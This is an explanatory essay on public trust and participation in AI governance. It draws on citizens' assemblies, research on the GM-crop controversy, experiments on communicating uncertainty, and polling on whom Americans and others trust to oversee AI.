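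Landemore has suggested different powers for such assemblies. Democracy Without Borders records that she and the philosopher John Tasioulas once proposed that a worldwide assembly replace or join the appointed members of OpenAI's board. Her August 2026 piece, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposed a global constitution for AI. AI chatbots would first consult hundreds of millions of people, then participants would deliberate with one another online, and finally local and national assemblies would feed into a global one. She compared the constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face some consequences for ignoring.

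The September proposal relies on assurance instead of coercion, so the assembly would not need the power to order anyone to stop. It might hear the evaluators' evidence and announce whether a lab had kept to an agreed pace, and rival labs and governments would then decide how to respond. Its influence would depend on whether both Washington and Beijing believed it. Earning that trust would be hard for members, some of whom would return home to countries that punish dissent.

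The acceptable pace of AI development is a different question from its actual pace. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to judging how much risk a society should bear, partly because this does not require them to diagnose an urgent technical incident. Whether a lab has secretly trained a larger model than it promised is a question of fact, and a lottery is a poor way to choose people to answer it. Citizens would have more to contribute to deciding which uses of AI are safe enough to speed up, which Tang's proposal on Japanese television would require. According to SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang said that safe uses such as translation should keep accelerating, and that computing power meant for "unknown territory" should go to them instead.

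No such assembly exists yet. The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance, was still designing a toolkit for community assemblies in September.

### Does legitimacy require participation?

Some philosophers doubt that controversial science needs any special form of public participation. Leading theories of political legitimacy hold, roughly, that a policy is legitimate if the people it affects could reasonably accept it. On one reading, the test is what they would accept if they were rational and knew the facts, which can be worked out without holding an assembly. John Rawls thought that laws on fundamental matters must rest on reasons all reasonable citizens can share. By that standard, the belief that GM food is unnatural does not count as such a reason, no matter how many members of a panel hold it.

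Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier allow a much wider range of reasons but require that everyone bound by a coercive law have sufficient reason to accept it. Their theory could make precaution harder to justify, since a ban on an AI model coerces its developer and customers, and a majority vote in an assembly would not remove their objections. Other theories base legitimacy on a fair procedure, but elections and parliamentary debate may be fair enough, since few people think a tax law must be discussed by a randomly chosen panel to be legitimate.

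These arguments defeat the claim that participation is always necessary. But the test of informed acceptance is difficult to apply to an uncertain risk, because nobody can be fully informed about it. What citizens accept after hearing experts disagree may be the best available evidence of what they could reasonably accept. Participation can also repair a fault in ordinary politics. Critics of GM crops had plenty of access to newspapers and parliaments, but the 1990 directive still left officials to decide which harms counted. The fault is larger with frontier AI, because most of the people a model might harm can't vote in the country that regulates it.

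### The objection from elected government

Citizens already have elected representatives, whom they can vote out for getting AI wrong. They have no such power over members of a mini-public, who are chosen by lottery and might serve for six weekends. The philosopher Cristina Lafont makes a related argument against giving mini-publics power over policy. Studying an issue changes members' minds, as intended, but then they no longer think like the people they are supposed to mirror. Everyone else has to defer to conclusions they have not reached themselves, much as they would defer to experts.

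Defenders reply that elections reveal little about what voters think of any one risk, because each candidate stands for many policies. Legislators also like to avoid unpopular choices, as European ministers did when they abstained on GM imports. An assembly that advises a legislature could make such avoidance more embarrassing without taking power from elected representatives. Irish citizens' assemblies work this way, leaving the decision to parliament and sometimes a referendum. Lafont's objection is much weaker against assemblies that only advise. This defence is harder to make for Landemore and Tang's assembly, because there is no world parliament for it to advise.

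The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the concentration on random selection and deliberation, and calls for research on enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. A trade union or a political party, unlike a temporary citizens' assembly, will still be there if a minister drops the assembly's recommendation two years later.

### Who briefs the citizens?

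Most members of an assembly on AI would know little about it at the start, so whoever writes the briefing papers, picks the speakers and words the question could lead them to an answer. Levidow examined participatory exercises on agricultural biotechnology in Denmark, Germany, France and Britain, and found that organisers generally kept the discussion to risks and how to regulate them. Participants who wanted to compare the technology with other kinds of farming had little success. In Germany in the early 1990s, environmental groups joined a long assessment of herbicide-resistant crops that took the crops as its starting point. The groups wanted to start from the problem of weeds, which would have let them argue for farming without herbicides, and they walked out before the end.

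The organisers' defence was that a discussion that starts from one crop can reach a conclusion, whereas one that starts from the future of farming may never finish. But the dispute shows that an honest exercise, with accurate briefings and critics taking part, can still settle the most important question before the discussion begins.

AI companies would have more ways to steer the process. Landemore wants to begin with the companies' own chatbots because nothing else reaches a billion people quickly, but she accepts that the models are not neutral. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries. The models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average respondent's, and they reflected less moral diversity than exists across the world. If such a model summarised what people in Nigeria and Norway wanted, it might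 make them sound more alike than they are. Her safeguards include having several models debate, so that there is a record of their disagreements, and letting later human assemblies amend or replace the first draft.

Organisers of ordinary assemblies can let known opponents jointly choose the expert witnesses and let members call others. They can also run two panels with different briefings and compare their recommendations. For an assembly on AI, one panel could receive material from people who fear catastrophe and the other from people who think the fear is overblown. If both panels wanted the same limit on a model, it would be hard to attribute that to the briefings. If they disagreed, the government would at least know, before announcing the result, that the choice of briefing had mattered.

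## What makes people distrust experts on risk

People who brief citizens' assemblies assume that members need some information to judge a risk. Many officials and scientists have gone further and assumed that people distrust experts because they know too little. Wynne and his colleagues instead blamed the past behaviour of the institutions that experts work for. Experts often fear that admitting uncertainty will make people stop trusting them. A regulator needs to know which explanation is right, because teaching people the science won't restore their trust if they lost it over a past cover-up.

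### Ignorance

In the European dispute over GM crops, the favourite evidence for the deficit model was a question in the 1999 Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. It asked whether it was true that genetically modified tomatoes contain genes and ordinary ones do not. 35% of respondents believed this, 35% gave the right answer, and 30% said they didn't know, but Marris and colleagues often heard people involved in the dispute say that 70% of the population believed it.

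*Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) provides far better evidence, combining 193 nationally representative surveys from 40 countries. After allowing for other differences between respondents, it found a small positive correlation between knowing scientific facts and thinking well of science. The link varied little between cultures and more between fields of science. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) later found a positive link in all but one of 144 countries.

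Knowledge is therefore related to attitudes, and critics of the deficit model are wrong if they deny it. But a small correlation leaves most of the variation in attitudes unexplained. A correlation of 0.1, for example, would mean that knowledge accounts for only 1% of it. The surveys also don't show whether the knowledge or the attitude came first, since people who like science may learn more about it. And someone can admire science in general but distrust the ministry that regulates pesticides.

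The link between knowledge and agreement with experts also seems to vary by issue. According to *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food*, people who knew more about GM food were more likely to agree that it was safe, but people who knew more about global warming were less likely to agree that humans were causing it.

The strongest recent support for the deficit model concerns people with extreme views. *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (Fernbach, Light and colleagues, 2019) asked more than 2,000 American and European adults how well they understood GM food, then tested their knowledge of science. The test included statements about genetics such as "All plants and animals have DNA". The most extreme opponents scored lowest and rated their own understanding highest. Among the strongest opponents, those who felt better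 informed tended to know less, whereas among people with milder views they tended to know more. The results were similar in the United States, France and Germany, and for gene therapy, but not for climate change.

A survey of British adults, *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, found that the strongest supporters and the strongest opponents of genetics both believed they understood it well, but only the strongest supporters did. Holding a strong opinion may make people feel well informed, even if the opinion didn't come from what they have learned.

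These findings are discouraging for anyone planning an information campaign. People with moderate views might listen, but learning a little more would probably change their attitudes only slightly. The strongest opponents, who have the most to learn, have little reason to think they need to. A quiz about DNA also leaves out much of what a person might reasonably consider when deciding whether to trust a regulator, such as whether it enforces its own rules.

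### Institutions' past conduct

Between September 1998 and autumn 1999, Marris and colleagues held discussions about food and farming with 55 groups in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The project, PABE, involved 432 participants and 70 two-hour sessions. Some groups consisted of churchgoers, unemployed people, parents of young children or people with scientific training. The researchers tried to exclude anyone who worked in farming or biotechnology and, except in Germany, did not tell participants beforehand that the main subject was GM organisms.

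Each discussion began with changes in food and farming generally. After about half an hour, the moderator introduced GM organisms with a short definition and some examples. Towards the end, the participants heard typical arguments from a regulator, a biotechnology company and an environmental group. The researchers supplied little information because they wanted to see what knowledge people would use without prompting.

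Most participants knew little about genetic modification and readily said so. One asked how it differed from grafting plants in the garden. Participants asked whether regulators had enough power and money to stand up to large companies, why nobody had told them about GM ingredients before the food reached the shops, and what plans existed in case something went wrong. They were not firmly opposed at first, but they became more hostile as the discussions went on and these questions remained unanswered.

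The participants used three kinds of everyday knowledge. They knew something about living things, for instance that bees fly from field to field, so they doubted that modified crops would stay where farmers planted them. They knew from experience, including in offices with unrealistic safety rules, that people often don't follow instructions. Above all, they remembered how companies and officials had behaved over earlier dangers.

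The participants saw BSE as a typical example of official behaviour, whereas policymakers often told the researchers that it had destroyed the public's trust in regulators. Participants also brought up asbestos, pesticides and, in France, water pollution from pig farms in Brittany. They had concluded from such cases that officials call products safe without being able to know that they are, and act on a danger only when campaigners or journalists force them to. They saw no sign that anyone had learned from these failures, so they expected officials to behave the same way with GM crops.

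A new food agency might be enough to reassure people who regard BSE as a freak failure. Those who think the failure was normal will wait to see whether the new agency behaves any better than the old ministry.

The participants assumed that nobody could foresee every long-term effect and did not demand zero risk, although officials and companies also complained that the public did. Participants objected when officials seemed to deny this uncertainty. When regulators said, as they typically did, that there was "no scientific evidence" of harm, participants regularly answered that an absence of evidence did not prove an absence of harm. Because they expected some surprises, they wanted to know whether the technology's purpose was important enough to justify them.

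Their view of medicines shows when they would have accepted a risk. They knew medicines could have terrible side effects, and some mentioned thalidomide. But they thought doctors told patients about the known dangers, patients could refuse treatment, and authorities could identify harm and withdraw the product. With unlabelled GM ingredients, they thought shoppers had no choice and doctors would have no way to trace an illness to its source.

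The researchers listed ten beliefs about the public that they called "myths". The table gives seven of them, leaving out those about ignorance, BSE and zero risk.

| What policymakers and others believed | What the researchers found in the groups |
|---|---|
| People are either for or against GM organisms | Most participants were ambivalent and judged each use separately |
| People accept GM medicines but reject GM food | They preferred the medicines, partly because they expected better testing and information, but had doubts about some medical uses too |
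| Europeans selfishly ignore hunger in poor countries | They liked the aim of feeding the poor but doubted that companies would pursue it |
| People want labels only so that they can choose what to eat | They also wanted labels in order to boycott producers and help trace any harm |
| People wrongly think that GM organisms are uniquely unnatural | They called pesticides and some conventional breeding unnatural too |
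| People object for ethical or political reasons unrelated to risk | Their ethical objections included the narrowness of official risk assessments |
| Sensational media manipulate the public | They judged media reports critically, though the project did not test media effects |

Focus groups can show how people reason about something new, but not how common each view is. The participants were not a representative sample, and in Spain and Germany they came from only one region. The researchers had also written the regulator's statement that so many participants criticised. All five national teams analysed the transcripts within a shared framework, and they considered whether this had made the countries look more alike than they were. For the last round they revised the discussion guide and recruited people with contrasting habits, and the results stayed much the same. But the people interpreting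 the answers had still expected to hear about institutions, which Wynne had argued for years were a bigger problem than public ignorance.

A survey from the same period supports the participants' emphasis on purpose. *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004) used Eurobarometer interviews with about 1,000 people in each of 17 countries. Of the respondents, 62% saw risks in GM food but no benefits, and 83% of this group opposed it. Another 18% saw both risks and benefits, and about half of them supported it. Of the 14% who saw benefits but no risks, 81% supported it.

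The figures suggest that both the risks and the missing benefits mattered, though the researchers concluded that the missing benefits mattered more. Among people who saw a risk, support was at least 35 percentage points higher if they also saw a benefit. Among those who saw a benefit, it was 29 points higher if they saw no risk. Only about a third of respondents saw any benefit. Some may have denied the benefits because they already disliked the food, but a leaflet proving that GM soya was safe would still have given most Europeans no reason to want it.

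The survey also fits the idea that trust affects how people see risks. Respondents said whether the government, industry and shops were doing a good or bad job on biotechnology. Among those who saw benefits, the odds of seeing no risks rose by about 50% with each step up this three-part trust scale.

PABE and the study by Fernbach and colleagues conflict on whether people who know little realize it. Participants in PABE's focus groups were modest about how little they knew, while the strongest opponents in the Fernbach study knew little but thought they knew a lot. This may be partly because PABE recruited people with no direct involvement in the dispute, most of whom turned out to be ambivalent. People may also be more modest among strangers than when filling in a questionnaire.

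Researchers still disagree about whether lack of knowledge explains public scepticism. Marris and colleagues wrote that it did not explain how the public responded to GM crops, and cited evidence that knowing more made people more sceptical or more divided. The much larger collection of surveys that Allum and colleagues analysed weakly suggests the opposite. PABE's groups with scientific training had similar concerns to the other groups, but they understood genetic modification no better, so the similarity doesn't show that knowing more about genetics makes no difference. PABE gives a good account of why ordinary people without strong views were suspicious, but a poor account of why the most determined opponents were.

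### Admitting uncertainty

The people in the focus groups said they distrusted officials who denied uncertainty. Several experiments have tested whether people trust officials who admit it, by showing them the same statistic with and without a warning that it might be wrong.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) begins with an experiment in which 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One version of the unemployment text gave only an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. Another added a range of 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third gave no range but said that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the numbers was 4.5 for the estimate alone, 4.3 with a range and 3.5 with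 the verbal warning.

In four online experiments with 4,249 people, admitting uncertainty with a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and admitting it with a verbal warning lowered trust by 0.55. With effects of these sizes, about 56% of people who saw the plain estimate would trust it more than the average person who saw the range, and about 71% would trust it more than the average person who saw the warning. Both shares would be 50% if admitting uncertainty had no effect.

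Trust in the people who produced the numbers changed less, falling by 0.21 standard deviations with the verbal warning and hardly at all with the range. One of the experiments used figures on migration, which divided Britons. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures and the officials less to begin with, but a warning affected them no differently from anyone else. The team also ran a trial on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about a real article on unemployment. Adding a range to the unemployment rate did not measurably reduce their trust in the figure or the statisticians.

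Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the test when the stakes were higher. Between March and May 2020, they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 would need hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% slightly lowered trust in the figure and had no clear effect on trust in its source. A verbal warning of uncertainty slightly lowered both. In a second study, 2,309 British adults read either an estimate of current deaths or a forecast for the following week. They saw the forecast as less certain, but trusted it and the people who produced it no less.

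Experts therefore have less to fear from admitting uncertainty than many of them think, at least if they can give a range. But admitting it did not increase trust in either of Kerr's studies, though some people recommend it as a cure for distrust. In an experiment that Kerr and colleagues cite, people who saw a range for future COVID deaths even expressed less trust in scientists generally than those who saw a single number.

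The participants in PABE could still have been right. They were angry about officials who had claimed certainty and later turned out to be wrong, whereas most of these experiments ended before anyone could discover a mistake. *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux et al., 2022) reports an experiment that included such a discovery. People received either a confident or a cautious announcement about a COVID vaccine and were then told that the vaccine worked less well than expected. Trust in the government fell further among those who had received the confident version. Admitting uncertainty may therefore lower trust slightly at first and help preserve it only if something later goes wrong.

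A body that assesses frontier AI may not be able to give a numerical range, which is the better way of admitting uncertainty. Statisticians can put a range on unemployment because they agree on how to calculate one. The AI Security Institute's directors had no such method for the loss of control over AI, so in their letter to the prime minister they could only call themselves "highly uncertain". That kind of statement did worst in the experiments, though results from a news item about jobs may not apply to a letter about a possible catastrophe.

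An institute could instead publish each evaluator's estimate separately, so that readers could see how far apart the estimates were. But this looks more like disagreement among experts than a margin of error, and people seem to react badly to such disagreement. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) found that experiments on disagreement among scientists often showed negative effects, while those on quantified error usually showed neutral or positive ones.

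Hiding disagreement among experts would hardly work with AI, because famous researchers publicly disagree about whether it could destroy humanity. An institute would do better to explain why its evaluators disagree and what evidence would change their minds. If it later revised its assessment, the change would then at least look like a response to evidence instead of a retreat.

### Losing trust and regaining it

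The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is easier to destroy than to create, which he called the *asymmetry principle*. He asked students to imagine living near a nuclear power plant and to judge how much various news stories would change their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as a cover-up of a safety problem, reduced trust far more than good news, such as careful staff training, increased it. The only good news that had a large effect was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down.

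Slovic gave several reasons why trust is easier to lose than to gain. An accident is a definite event that makes the news, whereas safe operation is mostly uneventful. People also give bad news more weight than good news and find its sources more believable. Once they distrust an organisation, they avoid contact that might change their minds, and they interpret its actions unfavourably.

His experiment exaggerates the point somewhat, because the good and bad stories were not equally informative. Almost any power station would train its staff, but only a badly run one would hide a safety problem, so even a perfectly logical observer would respond more strongly to the story about the hidden problem.

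Suppose that a trustworthy agency hides a serious finding in one year out of 100, that an untrustworthy one does so in one year out of five, and that the public always finds out. Someone who starts out 80% confident that the agency is trustworthy should be 83% confident after a year without a cover-up. After a year with one, they should be only 17% confident, and it would take about 14 years without a cover-up to get back to 80%. This doesn't require any bias against the agency, because a cover-up is much stronger evidence about whether it is trustworthy than a year without one.

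If trustworthy and untrustworthy agencies make honest mistakes equally often, such a mistake is no evidence of whether an agency is trustworthy, unless the agency tries to conceal it.

Research on GM food has also cast doubt on whether the asymmetry applies to everyone. Cummings and Lindberg (2024) cite a British survey by Poortinga and Pidgeon as support for Slovic, because bad news about GM food affected trust more than good news on average. But when Poortinga and Pidgeon separated people by their existing opinions in *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs* (2004), they found that those with clear views for or against GM food mostly interpreted events to fit those views. Bad news still affected people in the middle more than good news did.

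The students and the survey respondents were all predicting how they would react to imaginary events, which is weaker evidence than observing how trust changes over years. If the British result holds more widely, an agency's committed supporters will forgive a good deal, while its committed opponents will give it almost no credit. A scandal would do the most damage among undecided people, who might be most of the public when an AI regulator is new.

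### False alarms

Slovic's students judged people who ran a dangerous plant. An expert body can also lose trust by warning of something that never happens. The best evidence on this comes from weather forecasting, where warnings are frequent and people soon learn whether they were right.

Simmons and Sutter (2009) found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* that, other things being equal, American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of previous warnings had been false. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher when that share was one standard deviation higher. The most likely explanation is that residents had become less willing to take shelter, although the study did not ask people what they believed.

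Reducing false alarms isn't always the best answer, since a forecaster who warns less often will miss more tornadoes. In LeClerc and Joslyn's (2015) *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, participants used forecasts and advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. Slightly reducing false alarms didn't significantly affect whether people followed the advice. Giving them the probability of frost made them more likely to follow it and improved their decisions. Someone told there is a 30% chance of frost has no reason to feel deceived when the night stays warm.

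AI has already had one disputed false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive material. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Critics who thought the company had exaggerated the danger could point to the harmless release, while its defenders could reply that the delay had given others time to prepare.

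When a regulator keeps a dangerous-looking model off the market, critics can count even a successful precaution as another false alarm. Tornado forecasters don't have this problem, because everybody can see whether a tornado came. They can also build a record from thousands of warnings, which someone who warns of a single catastrophe can't do. An AI institute could partly make up for this by adding smaller forecasts that people can check within months, such as a forecast that a model will be able to break into a certain type of network by a certain date. A good record on those wouldn't prove that the institute was right about losing control of AI, but it would help distinguish the institute from a body that always raises the alarm.

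### Accepted facts and doubted motives

Ignorance seems to explain a small part of people's general attitudes to science, and perhaps more of why the most extreme opponents are so certain. Experts cause very little distrust by admitting uncertainty, and mostly when they are vague about it. The best explanation for why people with no fixed view were suspicious of the authorities over GM crops is the authorities' past conduct, though the evidence for this is largely what those people said about themselves.

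It also explains, as the deficit model can't, how someone can accept what experts have found and still distrust them. One PABE participant felt sure that somebody had tested the products, but still objected that "we don't know the impacts". Marris and colleagues report that people in the same discussions remarked that food had never been safer, then doubted that they would gain from making its production still more industrial. They didn't dispute the evidence on hygiene, but they couldn't have learned from any safety test what GM food was for or who would answer for mistakes.

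People may believe a test result but distrust experts' reasons for running that test rather than another, or for publishing the result when they did. Suppose an institute correctly reports that a new AI model can find flaws in hospital software. A doctor might accept the whole report and still suspect the institute of publicising hospital security because it is less awkward for the government than job losses. Having a second laboratory confirm the result wouldn't address that suspicion. The institute would have to publish how it chose its topics, who paid for the work and what it decided not to examine.

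Biotechnology companies have learned part of this lesson. Cummings, Lindberg and their co-authors interviewed supporters and critics of gene-edited food in the United States in 2018 and 2019. The supporters admitted that trying to correct the public's ignorance had failed with GM crops, and one said "we don't want GMO 2.0 to happen again". They now planned to talk less about science, emphasise values they shared with consumers and be more open.

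Openness would answer some of the questions Europeans had asked twenty years earlier. But the supporters still mainly wanted people to accept the product, and listeners who notice this may take the talk of shared values for a better sales pitch. The participants in PABE had reacted this way when companies promised that GM crops would feed the world. They approved of that goal, but the crops on sale mostly helped farmers in rich countries control weeds and insects.

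## Whom the public wants in charge of AI

Many Americans in the autumn of 2026 seemed to believe warnings about AI from people they distrusted. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a September poll for Politico in which about two thirds of adults saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Only 26% thought AI leaders were warning of this as a marketing stunt. But in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If both polls are accurate, at least 48% of Americans distrusted these leaders but did not dismiss their warnings as marketing.

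Pollsters have asked people whether they want somebody to oversee AI and whom they would trust to do it. Strong support for oversight does not show whom people would trust to provide it, though a politician could easily read it that way.

### How much oversight people want

Large majorities of Americans want more oversight of AI. Quinnipiac found that 91% thought it important for the country to set up guardrails, and that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, with 9% opposed. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) at the University of Pennsylvania, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October found that 80% of Democratic voters and 61% of Republican voters favoured stricter regulation, according to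 a Chinese-language report, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

British opinion is similar. In polling by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, 89% supported an independent AI regulator with the power to enforce its rules (TechRound, *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find*).

Most Americans would also like AI development to slow down. In a poll reported by the Associated Press, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In September, 55% told Reuters/Ipsos that a slowdown would be good and 13% that it would be bad (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). CBS News reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026).

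Other polls have found much more support for stopping. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify an outright pause. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found just under two thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. These polls took place at different times, but the wording probably explains much of the difference. When a poll doesn't offer a slowdown, some people who would be content with one may choose a pause instead.

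The answers also depend on whether a question asks people to accept a particular loss for the sake of safety. When Reuters/Ipsos asked which was more important for the United States, 73% chose developing AI safely and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Politico's respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the danger.

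These figures also don't measure how much people care. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in October that AI was not the issue that mattered most to the majority of Americans, and that it should not be. People who answer a pollster's question about AI may still vote based on other issues, such as the price of petrol.

### Doubts about every overseer

AI companies are among the groups Americans trust least to make decisions about AI. TokenFeed's *Americans Trust AI Companies Less Than Almost Anything Else* reports that Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025, and only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how people develop and use AI. The result is more believable because Anthropic is itself an AI company and had little reason to want it. Gallup (2026) likewise found that most Americans had little or no trust in how businesses use AI, and that this trust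 had declined.

The public doesn't trust politicians much more. In October, 57% of registered voters, including a third of Republicans, said the Trump administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, and 54% said the same of Congress. About 4 in 10 adults in the Associated Press poll trusted neither party on AI. Only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party would handle it better. In Britain, 84% feared that the government would put partnerships with large technology companies ahead of the public interest. Yet about 8 in 10 adults in the Associated Press poll said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

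*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, which asked 2,000 American adults about oversight and trust in March and April 2025. The first question was how important it was that "a responsible entity" should oversee the most capable AI systems and monitor their safety. On a ten-point scale, 78% answered 6 or more, and 48% answered 10. The wording may have raised the figures a little, since it would be odd to object to a responsible entity.

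RAND then asked whom people would trust most "to manage and operate" such systems. They could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight or "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who named an overseer chose one of the two partnerships.

Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion or preferring not to answer. In support of this, people who cared more about American leadership in AI were more likely to pick each of the other answers, even a foreign government, so "none of the above" probably attracted people who had thought less about the subject. But the list had no "don't know" option. It also had no scientific body or expert agency, so people who wanted one had to choose "none of the above", as did people who distrusted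 everyone or had no view.

RAND used the phrase "manage and operate" because it expected the public to find questions about governance too abstract. But operating a system is a different job from overseeing it. Someone who wanted a federal agency to test AI models might still have named private firms, because companies know how to run them. The survey is therefore better evidence about whom people want to run powerful AI than about whom they want to regulate it.

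For each extra point people gave the importance of oversight on the ten-point scale, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership instead of "none of the above" were about 23% higher, and their odds of choosing private firms were about 9% lower. People who worried most about China leading in AI were more likely to choose the US government or private firms.

### Choosing between whole arrangements

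If pollsters ask separately about safe AI and innovative AI, most people will say they want both. In a *conjoint experiment*, researchers instead show people two complete proposals and ask which they prefer. A computer picks each feature of a proposal separately and at random, so proposals that favour safety are no more likely than others to come from a government or to apply internationally. If people choose the proposals that favour safety more often over thousands of comparisons, the safety aim must be the reason.

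Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran such an experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or innovation. Either governments or technology firms would develop the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally. For each of three fields (the workplace, policing and warfare), respondents read a short account of AI's benefits and risks, then compared three pairs of proposals, making nine choices in total.

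Respondents chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. This gap slightly understates their preference for safety, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. When the aims differed, respondents chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time and the innovation proposal about 40%.

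The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. When one proposal came from a government and the other from technology firms, people chose the government's about 53% of the time. The experiment itself may have created part of this preference for government, which was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third fields people considered than in the first. This suggests that they began with hardly any preference and developed one during the experiment. For AI in the workplace, people had no clear preference between governments and firms.

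The averages also hide large differences between countries.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or technology firms | National or international rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety, less strongly | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
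| South Africa | Safety, less strongly | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that Brazilians and South Africans are more open to private rules because their states are less well equipped to govern complicated technology. China and the United States are the only two of the seven countries where people did not prefer international rules. This is a difficulty for anyone who, like Landemore and Tang, hopes for a global body, because these two countries dominate frontier AI and an international agreement would need their consent most.

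RAND's respondents seemed keener on international partnerships than Lundgren and Tallberg's American respondents, though both samples had about 2,000 people. The results may differ because the surveys offered different alternatives. Someone who distrusts the US government may favor a multinational partnership to run an AI system without thinking that American AI law should be written abroad.

Before the experiment, respondents also rated how far they agreed that AI needs regulation. The average was 5.28 on a seven-point scale, with country averages from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China. People with little trust in their government agreed about as much as people with a lot of trust in it. People can evidently want rules without trusting the government, so a new agency cannot count general support for AI regulation as support for itself.

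### Adding experts to the list

Lundgren and Tallberg offered only governments and technology firms as options. A few surveys have included experts, who do well in them. In a 2025 survey, Gallup asked who should test AI systems for safety before release and let people choose more than one answer. Independent experts got 72%, the government 48% and the company itself 37%. When it came to rules, 54% thought the government should write them and 53% thought companies should agree on them together. Many people seem happy for experts to do the testing while governments and companies share the rule-making.

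The Future of Life Institute asked more broadly who should determine how advanced AI develops. The public's top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth. The institute has an interest in showing that the public wants strict control, but that does not obviously favour scientists over national regulators, so the ranking is more reliable than its figures on a pause.

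These results are encouraging for expert-led governance, but they probably overstate the support that any real body would get. Respondents can imagine "independent experts" as whichever experts they trust, whereas a real body has named members, a budget and a history. For example, the evaluator METR seemed like an independent expert, but after Amodei named it, David Sacks attacked its connections with Anthropic. Gallup's 72% is best understood as support for independence itself, and any particular body would have to prove that it is independent.

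Comparing existing authorities avoids this problem. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, more people trusted the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China, according to Inside Telecom's *Nobody Trusts Anyone to Regulate AI, Research Finds*. Thirty years of disputes over GM crops have not ruined the EU's reputation as a regulator. People's trust in their own governments also varies widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which combines surveys from more than 30 countries, found it highest in Southeast Asia and lower in North America and Europe. An expert agency attached to the government would presumably start with more public goodwill in Southeast Asia than in those regions.

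### Where experts and the public differ

Experts might also use their authority differently than the public would like. *Most Americans don't trust AI* describes another Pew survey, which compared more than 1,000 AI experts with more than 5,000 American adults. About three quarters of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. The experts also thought AI would make jobs better, while the public expected it to take jobs away. Stanford's report also describes wide gaps between experts and the public over employment, the economy and health care.

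Experts stand to gain more from AI than most people do, so some of this optimism may be accurate about their own lives. But the survey that Alexander cited found fears of extinction among experts, who can expect AI to be good for their careers and still fear that it might end badly for everyone. In Pew's survey, majorities of both the experts and the public distrusted the government and private companies to regulate AI responsibly.

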